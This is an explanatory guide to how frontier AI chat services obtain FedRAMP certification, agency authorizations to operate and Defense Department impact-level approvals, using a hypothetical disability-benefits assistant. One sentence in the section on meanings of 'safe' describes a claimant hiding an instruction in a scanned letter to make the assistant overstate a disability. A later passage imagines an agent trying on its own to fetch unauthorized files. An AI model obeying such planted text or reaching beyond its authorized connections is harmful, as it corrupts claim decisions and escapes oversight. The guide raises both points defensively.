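# Safety and assurance requirements for deploying frontier AI in government and heavily regulated sectors

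## What a security clearance for an AI service is, and who decides what

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models available, and most organizations use them as a cloud service, sending text over a network to a model running on computers controlled by the vendor or its hosting company. A government agency, bank or hospital that does this may put other people's records on computers it doesn't control, so it has to show that this is acceptable before it starts. In the US government, the first step is usually a clearance, an official finding that agencies may use the service with a given kind of government data. This is separate from the security clearance given to people who handle secrets. The main civilian clearance comes from FedRAMP, a program that assesses the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. The Defense Department issues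 its own. With either clearance, each agency must still decide whether to authorize its own use of the service, a decision called an authorization to operate (ATO).

As a hypothetical example, an agency that pays disability benefits wants a chat assistant to summarize each claimant's file before a caseworker decides the claim. Its caseworkers read files that run to hundreds of pages of medical reports, wage records and letters.

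### Why the agency cannot simply subscribe

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), an agency keeps its security duties when it buys an AI service from a vendor. The act makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting information in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section, this duty extends to information that others hold on the agency's behalf and to systems that a contractor runs for it, so it covers case files on the vendor's servers. The agency must also test its safeguards at least once a year, and its chief information officer must ensure that staff comply.

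Some uses of AI need no cleared service. FedRAMP puts public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in the same class as search engines, provided staff enter only public or non-sensitive information. A coding assistant falls under the program if it works on a restricted repository, but not if it works on public code. Because the answer depends on the use, only the agency can judge whether a service needs clearance. FedRAMP suggests four questions: whether the service will handle sensitive federal information, whether the agency needs its own centrally administered account space, whether the service will connect to the agency's sign-on and security monitoring, and whether other agencies could use it too. For the benefits assistant, the answer to all four questions is yes.

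If an agency installs a model on cloud infrastructure that it manages itself, FedRAMP covers the infrastructure but not the installed software. FISMA still applies, and the agency still needs an ATO. FedRAMP also covers only unclassified information and excludes national security systems. The Defense Department grades services by its own "impact levels", which run from public information up to Secret.

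FedRAMP cannot punish an agency that skips these steps. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office audit agencies for compliance. According to FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* page, their audits have already produced findings against agencies that followed outdated processes or failed to adopt FedRAMP's properly.

### From the information to the safeguards

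Congress left the technical standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Risk Management Framework is the procedure agencies follow. NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) lists seven steps: prepare the organization, categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess whether they work, authorize the system, and monitor it from then on.

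Categorizing comes early because most of the later work depends on it. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually cited as FIPS 199, takes three objectives from the statute. Confidentiality fails when someone discloses information without authorization, integrity when someone changes or destroys it without authorization, and availability when people cannot reach the information or the system. For each objective, the agency rates the harm a failure could do as low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic). Significant harm to individuals is rated moderate, while loss of life or life-threatening injury is rated high.

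The agency rates every type of information in the system this way, and the system then takes the highest rating under each objective, which NIST calls the high water mark:

system rating for an objective = the maximum, over all information types in the system, of the rating for that objective

Suppose the benefits agency rates its case files moderate for confidentiality, since a leak of medical and financial records would seriously harm claimants. It rates them moderate for integrity, since an altered file could stop someone's income, and low for availability, since caseworkers can still read the files when the assistant is down. Staff rosters, also in the system, rate low on all three. The system takes the higher rating in each category, so it is rated moderate, moderate and low. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of these ratings sets the overall level, which here is moderate.

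Now suppose that a few files contain the new address of a claimant in hiding from a violent partner. Disclosure could lead to a death, so the confidentiality rating rises to high, and so does the rating of the whole system, however few such files there are. The agency may well prefer to keep those files away from the assistant.

An important limitation for AI is that the method bases its ratings almost entirely on the information a system handles, not on what the software does with it. NIST conceded in 2004 that running programs need protection too, but assumed for simplicity that the information's ratings would cover the worst case. That was reasonable for a database. But two AI assistants that read the same files will get the same category even if one summarizes them accurately and the other invents diagnoses. An agency can use its judgment to raise a rating, as the managers of a power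 plant do in one of NIST's examples, but those managers do so because of what a breach could expose.

A system's category guides the choice of controls. NIST (2024) defines a control as a countermeasure that protects confidentiality, integrity and availability or manages privacy risk; account management and audit logging are typical. NIST Special Publication 800-53 catalogs more than a thousand controls. Agencies start from the baseline set for their system's level, adjust it, and fill in the values that NIST leaves open. The catalog covers both how strong a safeguard is, which NIST calls "functionality", and how much confidence anyone can have in it, which NIST calls "assurance". A vendor may have excellent encryption but poor evidence for it, and an assessor will ask about both.

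### Model, service, system and mission

People say "the AI" for at least four things, and different officials answer for them.

| | In the example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model**: the trained weights, in effect a very large file of numbers | The vendor's language model | Nobody, under these procedures |
| **Service**: the hosted software through which customers reach the model | The vendor's government chat product, with its servers, interface and logs | FedRAMP, by certification; for defense data, the Defense Information Systems Agency |
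| **System**: what the agency builds around the service | The assistant, connected to the case files and the staff sign-on, with its settings and procedures | The agency's authorizing official, by ATO |
| **Mission**: the work that the system serves | Deciding disability claims | The agency's leaders and program managers, within the law |

None of these approvals covers a model's weights alone. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the ATO process as an evaluation of people, processes and technology together, for a specific mission. The same software needs a separate ATO when it is used for a different mission with different staff and procedures. So a vendor that advertises a "FedRAMP-authorized model" is at best using shorthand, because the certification covers one version of one service. It does not cover the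 same weights running behind the vendor's consumer website.

The authorizing official can "formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable level of risk, according to NIST's *authorizing official* entry. The ATO is that official's signed decision. NIST's *Approval to Operate* entry says the signer explicitly accepts the risk to the agency's operations and reputation, to individuals, to other organizations and to the nation, based on an agreed set of controls. Contractors may carry out the assessment beforehand but may not accept the risk, which Carroll notes is a government function under FISMA.

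The certification is evidence for that decision and cannot stand in for it. Enough people missed the difference that FedRAMP changed its vocabulary. Until 2026 it issued "authorizations" at Low, Moderate and High; it now issues "certifications" in Classes A to D. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* blames the old wording for a widespread belief that one FedRAMP authorization accepted the risk for the entire government. Its current advice to agencies is blunt: ["Do not simply ATO a cloud service offering itself!"](#) 

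The thing to authorize, FedRAMP explains, is the agency's own information system, which relies on the service as an outside component.

Agencies must presume that a FedRAMP certification is adequate evidence of the provider's work. Under the rules of FedRAMP (2026), an agency may ask a certified provider to clarify its material, but may not require more than FedRAMP does unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies the program. Vendors should still expect paperwork after they win a contract. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) document *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026) tells cloud providers to be ready, after award, to supply security and privacy documents for VA's own determination, and more if the process requires it. If an agency requests something beyond the certification package, the vendor can reasonably ask whether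 the agency has made the required finding.

### Who answers for which part

Three organizations run the benefits assistant, and each operates some of the controls, a division FedRAMP calls shared responsibility. The infrastructure provider manages the buildings, the hardware and the underlying network. The model vendor maintains and patches the chat service's code and decides which of its own engineers can access customer data. The agency decides which caseworkers have accounts, which files the assistant can open and how long to keep conversations. It also trains its staff.

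Inheritance saves an agency work. If the infrastructure provider already operates a control, the agency can record that it relies on that control instead of implementing it again. Carroll reports that applications designed for the government's pre-secured computing platforms can inherit more than 80 percent of their required controls. A chat service connected to an old case-file system may inherit far fewer.

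Failures can be divided between the vendor and the agency in the same way. The vendor's controls have failed if a thief uses one of its engineers' passwords, and the agency's controls have failed if a caseworker who has moved to another office can still read claimants' files through the assistant. Under FISMA, the agency head is responsible for protecting the information in both cases.

FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* guidance tells agencies to start with their own needs and leave the provider's list of controls for later. The benefits agency would first write down who will use the assistant, on which files, and for what, including the uses it means to prohibit. Then it categorizes the system, selects controls, and compares certified services. When comparing them, it has to check which features are inside the certification boundary, because a vendor may add features that the certification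 does not cover. It also has to check whether it can export the logs and switch off features it has not approved. If agency policy allows, it can run a short pilot, but only with public or other negligible-impact information, which rules out real case files.

Next, the agency configures the assistant, tests the part it is responsible for and gives the results to the authorizing official. The ATO should name the approved use, the information the assistant may handle, the system boundary, the required settings and any restrictions. Here it might allow the assistant to write summaries for caseworkers but not to recommend decisions. The agency then monitors its own controls and reads the provider's ongoing reports.

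The tests FedRAMP lists for this stage cover sign-on, logs, security settings and incident drills. They do not check whether the summaries are correct, although the agency may add a test for that.

### Three meanings of "safe"

An official who asks whether the assistant is safe could be asking about security, reliability or resistance to misuse. Security means that intruders cannot read the files, alter them or shut the system down. Reliability means that the assistant's answers and actions are right, for example that a summary does not leave out the one medical report that supports the claim. Resistance to misuse means that people with access to the assistant cannot easily use it for harm, such as forging medical evidence.

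The three partly overlap. For example, a claimant could hide an instruction in a scanned letter telling the assistant to describe the disability as severe. This attack would make the summary unreliable without anyone stealing a password.

Federal security standards deal mainly with the first meaning. OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* states that FedRAMP's primary purpose is to help agencies choose cloud services with appropriate safeguards for the security of the information they process. The standards also give reliability some attention. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* counts human and machine errors among the threats to a system, along with deliberate attacks, and recognizes that authorized uses of personal data can also harm people. But to set a system's security category, agencies use the FIPS 199 definition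 of a loss of integrity, which covers only *unauthorized* modification of information. An approved assistant that writes a false summary has done nothing unauthorized, even if the summary is saved to the case record. One could argue that the saved summary is still a failure of integrity under the statute, which uses the broader term "improper" modification.

NIST is developing overlays that adapt its control catalog for AI. It renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) because an executive order of September 29, 2026 has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays also focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability. By October 20, 2026, the project had listed a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST (2026) proposed releasing the generative AI overlay, which would cover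 the benefits assistant, after the one for predictive AI. A separate draft guide for developers covers misuse, and NIST said that mapping the guide's practices to the control catalog was still pending.

An authorizing official can therefore have a complete and accurate security package and still know very little about how the assistant will summarize a file. Every certification, contract clause and regulator's demand on a supplier raises the question of which of the three meanings it tests.

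## Obtaining FedRAMP certification for an AI service

A vendor that wants to sell the benefits agency a chat assistant has to decide early whose certification the assistant will run under. It can certify its own service, offer its model through a cloud that FedRAMP has already certified (such as Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's), or move its product into a platform company's certified environment. If it publishes the model's weights, it can also let the agency install them on certified infrastructure. Only a vendor that certifies its own service has to choose a class and a type of certification and assemble the evidence.

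### Selling through a certified cloud

Until recently, AI companies like Anthropic and OpenAI had no FedRAMP approval of their own and typically reached agencies through cloud providers that had it, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. A new applicant usually needed an agency to sponsor it. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that at the start of fiscal year 2025, final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes almost two. Little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

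A lab that sells its models through a certified cloud does not have to apply for certification itself. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives customers access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock, which it offers in GovCloud, its cloud regions for government and regulated customers. AWS tells agencies that the models there run "inside the same compliance boundary" and need no additional procurement or vendor onboarding. The lab inherits Amazon's data centers, network protections and certification, and the agency keeps its existing account and contract. Similarly, Microsoft (2024) added GPT-4o to its government cloud in August 2024 under a FedRAMP High authorization that covered its Azure OpenAI service.

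AWS announces approvals model by model, but the service holds the certification. Anthropic notes in its guidance for public-sector customers that they rely on the hosting platform for compliance. Agencies can check an AWS announcement to see which models they may now use inside the certified service.

A lab that relies on a cloud provider's FedRAMP authorization gives up control over when its models reach government customers. In May 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced the approval of Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku and two versions of Llama 3, all from the first half of 2024. The wait has since shortened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached commercial Bedrock in September 2025, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (2025), and AWS (2025) opened it to GovCloud customers on November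 10, at least 41 days later. AWS (2026) added Claude Fable 5.1 to GovCloud on September 1, 2026, when it still described the model as Anthropic's most capable frontier model.

The available models differ by provider. In late April 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-5.1 as new in its government cloud, when OpenAI was already offering agencies GPT-5.5 through its own certified service. Amazon's customers got GPT-5.4 in June. An agency choosing between providers should therefore compare their model lists in the week it decides.

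The benefits agency should also ask when each model became available in the government region and when the certification began to cover it, because availability can come first. AWS made GPT-5.4 available in GovCloud on June 3, 2026 (AWS, 2026). AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced FedRAMP High approval for OpenAI's GPT models 22 days later. The same announcement covered several models with published weights, which had been available for 57 days, since April 29 (AWS, *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). If the agency had loaded real case files into one of those models in May because the model was in GovCloud, it would have been relying on an approval that did not exist yet.

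A lab also inherits any security gaps that the host's reviewers let through. Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* that FedRAMP authorized a large Microsoft cloud product even though government reviewers could not vouch for its security and the company had for years failed to explain fully how it protects sensitive information as it moves between servers. The case is a good reason for an agency to read the host's certification package before relying on it and to record which gaps it is accepting.

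### Certifying one's own service

OpenAI's models are available in the Amazon and Microsoft government clouds, and since April 2026 the company has also had a certification for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API platform, the interface through which other software calls its models. The main benefit so far is speed. OpenAI (2026) offered agencies GPT-5.5 in the same announcement as the certification. When the GPT-5.6 models followed in August, Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported that they were covered by the existing certification, so OpenAI did not have to apply again.

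By late November 2026, the government version had every flagship GPT model in OpenAI's commercial API, but not the specialized models for images, speech, transcription and life science, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. So the newest general-purpose models now arrive with little or no delay, but product features lag behind the commercial version. On the web, government users have only the basic chat mode. Their web search uses pages OpenAI has stored, so a caseworker looking up a benefits rule might get last month's version.

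The gap between the commercial and government versions is closing quickly. In October, OpenAI supported its coding tool for government customers only on the command line, and they had to use a specific version and request a configuration file. About a month later, it listed a desktop application with work and coding modes, automations and plug-ins. OpenAI still warns that commercial release announcements do not necessarily apply to the government version.

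Software that calls the models through the government version must use a separate government address, and a request from a government account to the commercial address fails with an error. An agency that has been using commercial ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to transfer its conversations in a one-time migration. Attached files do not transfer, although links to them may still appear in the conversations, so staff should download anything they need before the move.

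Certification has no standard price. In early 2026, FedRAMP requested comments on the reporting of assessment costs. The work required is clearer. OpenAI says its security and engineering teams worked through implementation, evidence collection, validation and several cycles of review. The vendor must also pay an independent assessor and, after certification, run and document a government version alongside the commercial one.

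Customers may bear some of the cost of certification. Anthropic charges $60 per seat per month for Claude for Government, its product for agencies and contractors, with usage limits and no extra consumption charge. Claude Enterprise, which has no FedRAMP certification, costs $20 per seat plus a charge for use. The two prices aren't directly comparable, since a heavy user could easily pay more for Claude Enterprise. Federal agencies have had a lower-priced offer, at $1 a month.

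### Borrowing a platform's certification

Some companies get an environment certified and let other vendors run their software in it. In June 2026 the defense technology firm Vannevar used one of them, Knox Systems, to obtain FedRAMP High authorization for its AI-based homeland security systems (Edwards, 2026, *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech*). This arrangement suits a firm that has a finished application but no staff to build a government cloud. The vendor inherits most of the hosting controls but still has to secure its own code. It also becomes dependent on the platform, so if Knox lost its certification, Vannevar would have to find another host or apply for authorization itself.

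Press releases about this route tend to be loosely worded, so a buyer should check which company holds the certification. Anthropic's guidance calls Claude for Government "FedRAMP-High authorized". Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* describes the product as deployed inside an authorized environment. Both can be true, but an authorizing official needs to know which company is responsible for which controls, and the official record is a more reliable source for this than the product page.

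### Letting the agency run open weights

FedRAMP does not assess a model that an agency installs on infrastructure it manages itself, so the model's developer needs no certification. The agency could install new weights on the day of their release if its own authorizing official agreed. However, the agency has to do most of the work that a vendor would otherwise do, including patching the software that runs the model, controlling access to it, keeping the logs and paying for the hardware.

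This is different from using an open-weight model that a cloud provider hosts. OpenAI publishes the weights of its GPT OSS models, but Amazon runs the models on Bedrock, and agencies had to wait 57 days for them to be approved. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov falls between the two arrangements. The agency installs and manages the chat interface in its own Microsoft cloud, so it is responsible for a part of the system that OpenAI runs in the certified version.

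### Which class

A vendor seeking certification for its own service now applies under the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP released in June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* explains that they replace years of narrative guidance with individual rules that use the words "must", "should" and "may". The machine-readable version is the official text, and the website is a convenience copy.

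Services fall into four classes. According to FedRAMP (2026), Class A is the entry level, and Classes B and C correspond to the old Low and Moderate levels. Class D corresponds to the old High level, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The evidence requirements below come from FedRAMP (2026). The rows on automated checks and past metrics apply only to 20x, the newer type of certification, which relies on measured outcomes.

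| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former name | FedRAMP Ready (a preliminary status) | Low | Moderate | High |
| Independent assessment from the past 3 months | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated checks for each Key Security Indicator (20x) | Optional | 1 recommended | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Past metrics for each indicator (20x) | Optional | Recommended | 6 months | 18 months |
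| 20x applications open | August 3, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | Planned for early 2027 |

The benefits agency rated its system moderate, so it would normally look for a Class C service. If it let the assistant read the files of claimants in hiding, the rating would rise to high and the agency would look for a Class D service.

Class A lets a young company get onto the list with an audit it may already have. The applicant needs an assessment completed within the past 12 months. This can be an earlier FedRAMP review, a GovRAMP assessment (the counterpart for state and local government) or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how a company's controls worked over a period of time. The applicant must also address seven Key Security Indicators, such as restricting network traffic and automating account management. FedRAMP asks applicants to summarize what they did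 rather than just refer to a SOC 2 report.

Class A is meant to be temporary. Once the service has a federal customer, the vendor has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, and every upgrade requires a new application. A vendor that knows its customers hold moderate-impact data may save effort by preparing for Class C from the start.

### Which type

FedRAMP is phasing out Rev5, the older type of certification, which is based on a written account of each security control. The new rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, and FedRAMP will accept no applications for new Rev5 certifications after June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

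Rev5 normally requires an agency sponsor, which must complete its own ATO for the service and send FedRAMP the signed letter before the vendor can apply. Since August 10, 2026, vendors that lost their sponsor or hold the old FedRAMP Ready status have been able to use two temporary routes that don't require one, but only for Classes B and C. A 20x applicant goes directly to FedRAMP, without a sponsor. That difference alone would lead many AI companies to choose 20x, because sponsors have been hard to find. OpenAI had asked its first enterprise customer, the US Agency for International Development, for help with the process, but the administration mostly shut that agency down in early 2025.

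Class D is the exception because FedRAMP does not yet offer it under 20x. FedRAMP published draft requirements for a pilot with cloud-hosted services on October 15, 2026, and its July schedule put the start of the pilot late in the year and full availability early in 2027. For now, a vendor that wants Class D for its own service needs Rev5 and an agency sponsor. If the 20x version were not available until after June 11, new applicants would temporarily be able to get Class D only inside someone else's certified environment. A vendor with a willing sponsor and customers who hold high-impact data therefore has a reason to pursue Rev5 quickly, while almost everyone else should start with 20x.

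FedRAMP forbids a vendor from seeking both Rev5 and 20x certification for the same service without a sponsor. A vendor may combine a sponsored Rev5 certification with a 20x one, but FedRAMP strongly discourages this as complex and confusing. Moving to a lower class requires a new application, and the vendor should give 120 days' notice.

### The package and its deadlines

Before applying, the vendor has to get the service listed on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public catalog of certified services and applicants. The vendor must then fill in the application form itself. FedRAMP used to let assessors apply on a client's behalf, but the new rules ban this because it became unclear who was responsible for the information. A consultant may still help prepare the material, but the vendor is responsible for any errors.

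The application includes a certification package, which contains an overview of the service, at least an example of the ongoing certification report that customers will regularly receive, and a security decision record. The record is the main part of the package and describes, for each applicable requirement, what the vendor did, how the vendor checks that it works, and what the assessor found. Where FedRAMP has defined a format, the vendor must supply the information as structured data files so that agencies can load them into their own tools and compare services.

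The vendor must verify everything in the package within the seven days before applying. Under the old practice, an agency might read a long document describing a system as it had been many months earlier. The seven-day limit is very hard to meet by hand, so a vendor will have to automate most of its evidence collection.

A vendor can use an independent assessment for up to three months after it is finished. From then until the assessment is nine months old, the assessor can update it by reviewing only what has changed. After that, the vendor needs a new one. For an AI company that changes its product every week, even the shorter review could be substantial, so it makes sense to book the assessor only when the rest of the package is nearly ready.

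### How a vendor proves a Key Security Indicator

The Key Security Indicators cover ordinary cloud security, not the model's outputs. A 20x vendor must show that it meets each indicator and continues to meet it. FedRAMP leaves the method to the vendor but sets the minimum number of automated checks.

Under the indicator on restricting network traffic, the chat service's servers should accept connections only from approved sources. One automated check might compare the firewall settings with an approved list every hour. Another might try to connect from outside through a channel that should be closed, and report a failure if it succeeds. Using both checks is better than using either alone. For example, only the connection attempt would reveal an equipment fault that lets traffic through despite correct settings. With these two checks, the vendor would meet the Class C minimum for this indicator,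 but it would need two more for Class D.

The number of checks is a crude measure, because a vendor could write two scripts that read the same settings file and both miss the same fault. The assessor is responsible for noticing this. When the firm 360 Advanced assessed the AI search company Perplexity in 2026, it said it had examined the indicators, the automated methods behind them and the machine-readable evidence, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

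The vendor also keeps the results. An hourly check produces about 4,400 results in six months, which an agency can use to see whether the firewall was configured correctly throughout that period or only during the week of the audit. Class C requires at least six months of this history, and Class D at least 18. If a new service has not been running with these metrics for long enough, the vendor can instead have the measurements in place and commit to collecting them from then on. Many AI products are less than 18 months old, so the first Class D packages for AI services may contain much less history than the table lists. The authorizing official should check when the metrics began.

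### The AI priority track

In August 2025, before any of these rules were in force, the council of federal chief information officers urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize AI chat services. FedRAMP agreed within a week. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, announced the change and promised extra support for qualified companies, but warned that the effort would affect the timelines of other FedRAMP projects.

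To qualify, a service had to provide conversational AI for routine and repeated use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) set five further criteria:

- It has the management features that large organizations expect, including single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, access by role, and usage analytics.
- It guarantees that customer data stays separate and protected, and that nothing a model learns from training on a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission.
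- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the council of chief information officers specifically recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.
- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

Of the five criteria, only the one on data separation concerns the model, and it covers where the model's training information may go. A chatbot that regularly invented medical findings could have met all five. FedRAMP used the track to decide whose security to review first, and agencies should not treat it as evidence of anything else.

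The track's most valuable benefit at the time was that companies on it needed no sponsor. It no longer offers that advantage because any 20x applicant can now apply without one.

### How long it took OpenAI and Perplexity

FedRAMP accepted ChatGPT Enterprise as the first priority service on September 2, 2025. OpenAI planned to complete a 20x authorization at the Low level by early November, which fits the two-month criterion. A lapse in funding shut down the federal government from October 1 to November 12. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI announced an authorization at the Moderate level. It did not mention Low, so it may have reached that level earlier or skipped it.

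The Moderate announcement came 237 days after acceptance, almost four times the two-month aim. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the aim applied to the pilot's first phase, at Low, and OpenAI could not finish a Moderate certification until FedRAMP had designed it. FedRAMP did not announce the second phase, in which it tested Moderate, until September 24, and it named the last participants only in January 2026.

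Perplexity had a smoother start. It became the second AI company on the prioritization track on November 19, 2025 (Nazzaro, 2025, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*). FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* first lists the company as certified on February 1, 2026, at Class B. The process took 74 days, two weeks longer than the target. Perplexity reached Class C nearly nine months later, on October 28.

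Two companies are a small sample, but a vendor planning a budget could reasonably infer from them that the entry-level result may come in a few months and that Class C takes most of a year. In June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported a shorter time of 30 days or less from submission to authorization, but that excludes the months a vendor spends preparing the package.

### The marketplace at the end of 2026

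Perplexity's Class C certification was the first full one under the new rules. Every earlier 20x certification at Class B or C came from the pilot, and FedRAMP has labeled them as pilot certifications since October 21. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) lists seven services in Class A, 12 pilot certifications in Class B, and about 14 in Class C, plus Perplexity's, as of November 3. No service had a full 20x certification in Class B or any 20x certification in Class D. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process.

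OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot certification in Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B. On those listings alone, the benefits agency could consider ChatGPT but not Gemini for its moderate case files. However, Google's cloud platform hosts models at FedRAMP High.

The pilot certifications remain valid, but their holders must follow the new rules from January 1, 2027. FedRAMP allows a grace period for most of these rules until the holder's first independent assessment that starts after that date. An agency that plans to rely on ChatGPT or Gemini through 2027 should ask when that assessment will be.

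As of November 23, Anthropic had begun the 20x process but was not yet certified. FedRAMP listed its 20x offering as in "initial implementation", with no agency authorizations and its class unknown. For now, an agency that wants to use Claude with sensitive data has to go through Claude for Government, Amazon or Google. For coding, it has to go through Amazon or Google, because Claude for Government does not yet include Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

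The marketplace has become more useful for checking such claims because, since November, each product page has shown which outside services the product depends on, whether those are certified, and when each part of the product became available. The dates can still be misread. Perplexity's page lists February 1 as the date the service was first certified, but that was for Class B. Its Class C certification began almost nine months later.

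## Obtaining a Defense Department impact-level authorization

A vendor needs more than a FedRAMP certification to handle the Defense Department's sensitive data. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, grades cloud services by impact level. Above the lowest level, a service needs a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which reuses the FedRAMP assessment and adds its own requirements. Most of these concern who runs the service, who shares its hardware and how it connects to military networks.

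Suppose a military medical board wants an assistant like the benefits agency's to summarize the records of injured service members before the board decides whether they can stay in the military. Medical records are controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires the government to protect, so the board needs a service at IL4 or higher.

### What each level requires

The table follows DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), in the edition of January 30, 2025.

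| | IL2 | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data allowed** | Public information and some low-sensitivity internal information | Controlled unclassified information and other mission data | The same, where it needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | Classified information up to Secret |
| **FedRAMP baseline** | Moderate or High | Moderate or High | High | High |
| **Added controls** | None | Defense Department additions, plus others that depend on the data | As IL4, but to a higher standard, with extra controls for national security systems | As IL5 for national security systems, plus a set for classified information |
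| **Separation** | May share hardware with the public | Strong virtual separation from other customers | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | Dedicated, self-contained infrastructure |
| **Location** | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction, in a facility approved for classified information |
| **Who may administer it** | People of any nationality | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents | As IL4, with a deeper background check for staff who can see customer data | US citizens with a security clearance |
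| **Network connection** | The internet | The department's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway | As IL4 | The department's Secret network |

Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026) lists a newer edition, V1R6, dated December 2025. Knox, which sells hosting to vendors that need these authorizations, also says that IL2 services must be physically separate from non-government customers, whereas the January 2025 edition let them share infrastructure with anyone. Either DISA tightened the rule or Knox misread it, so a vendor should check each requirement in the edition its assessor will use. According to Knox, the numbering skips 1 and 3 because DISA merged those levels into 2 and 4 without renumbering the rest.

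The civilian procedure sets a system's overall level at the highest of its three ratings, which cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact levels leave out availability. IL2 and IL4 assume moderate confidentiality and integrity, and IL5 and IL6 assume high. DISA checks availability only against the FedRAMP baseline, so the medical board would have to write an uptime requirement into the contract if it could not work without its assistant.

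The choice between IL4 and IL5 is partly a matter of judgment. Both levels cover controlled unclassified information, and the guide describes the harm from a leak at either level as a "serious adverse effect". National security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces, must go to IL5 or higher. For everything else, the official who categorizes the information decides whether it needs the extra protection. If the medical board's official chose IL5, the board could no longer use a service that shares hardware with commercial customers. However, another passage in the guide says that logical separation can be enough at IL5, and DISA noted that it was reviewing the section.

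The added controls are mostly detailed versions of familiar safeguards. Schellman's *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements (SRG)* (2024), written by a firm that carries out these assessments, lists them for the guide's previous edition. After three failed logins, for example, an administrator stays locked out until another administrator intervenes, and customers control their own encryption keys. Schellman estimates that the department may impose about 178 further controls and settings on a national security system at IL5, and advises vendors to find out early whether their service will count as one.

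For AI agents, the network gateway may matter more than any other single control. It lets the cloud service answer requests from inside the military network but blocks traffic that starts in the cloud unless it has been specifically authorized. The medical board's staff could send a file and get a summary back, but an agent that tried on its own to fetch another file from a records system inside the network would fail unless the department had authorized that connection beforehand. The gateway protects only the network, so the vendor still has to secure the assistant.

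### Whether IL7 exists

Since May 2026, department officials have also spoken of "Impact Level 7". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as covering top secret and other highly sensitive information, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* mentions only "highly restricted data".

DISA's January 2025 guide has no IL7. It stops at Secret, leaves higher classifications to other policies, and notes that the intelligence community offers approved cloud services above Secret. Knox's account of the December 2025 edition likewise lists four levels, ending at IL6. So IL7 seems to be a convenient name for networks with their own rules, and a vendor cannot prepare for it from a public checklist. The vendor should ask its government customer which rules apply and which official will sign the authorization.

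### From sponsor to provisional authorization

The Defense Department treats a FedRAMP authorization at Moderate or High as an automatic IL2 authorization, so providers do not apply for IL2 separately. DISA can withdraw the IL2 authorization in writing if a service becomes too risky.

For IL4 and above, the vendor needs a sponsor from within the department, such as a military service or a defense agency. The sponsor applies through a DISA website. An AI company that chose FedRAMP 20x to avoid finding a sponsor will still need one if it wants military customers with sensitive data.

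An independent assessor then tests the service and can cover the FedRAMP and Defense Department requirements in one assessment. A service that passes at one level automatically gets the levels below it, so a vendor that expects to need IL5 should have the assessor test for IL5 from the start.

How much testing remains depends on which authorizations the service already has. The guide gives preference to services approved by FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board, because defense officials took part in those reviews, but the government replaced that board in 2024. If another agency has authorized the service, DISA reuses the evidence but checks it carefully, since a civilian agency may have accepted risks that the military should not. If no earlier authorization exists, a defense organization can pay for a full assessment, but for a commercial service it must show that nothing else meets a validated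 mission need.

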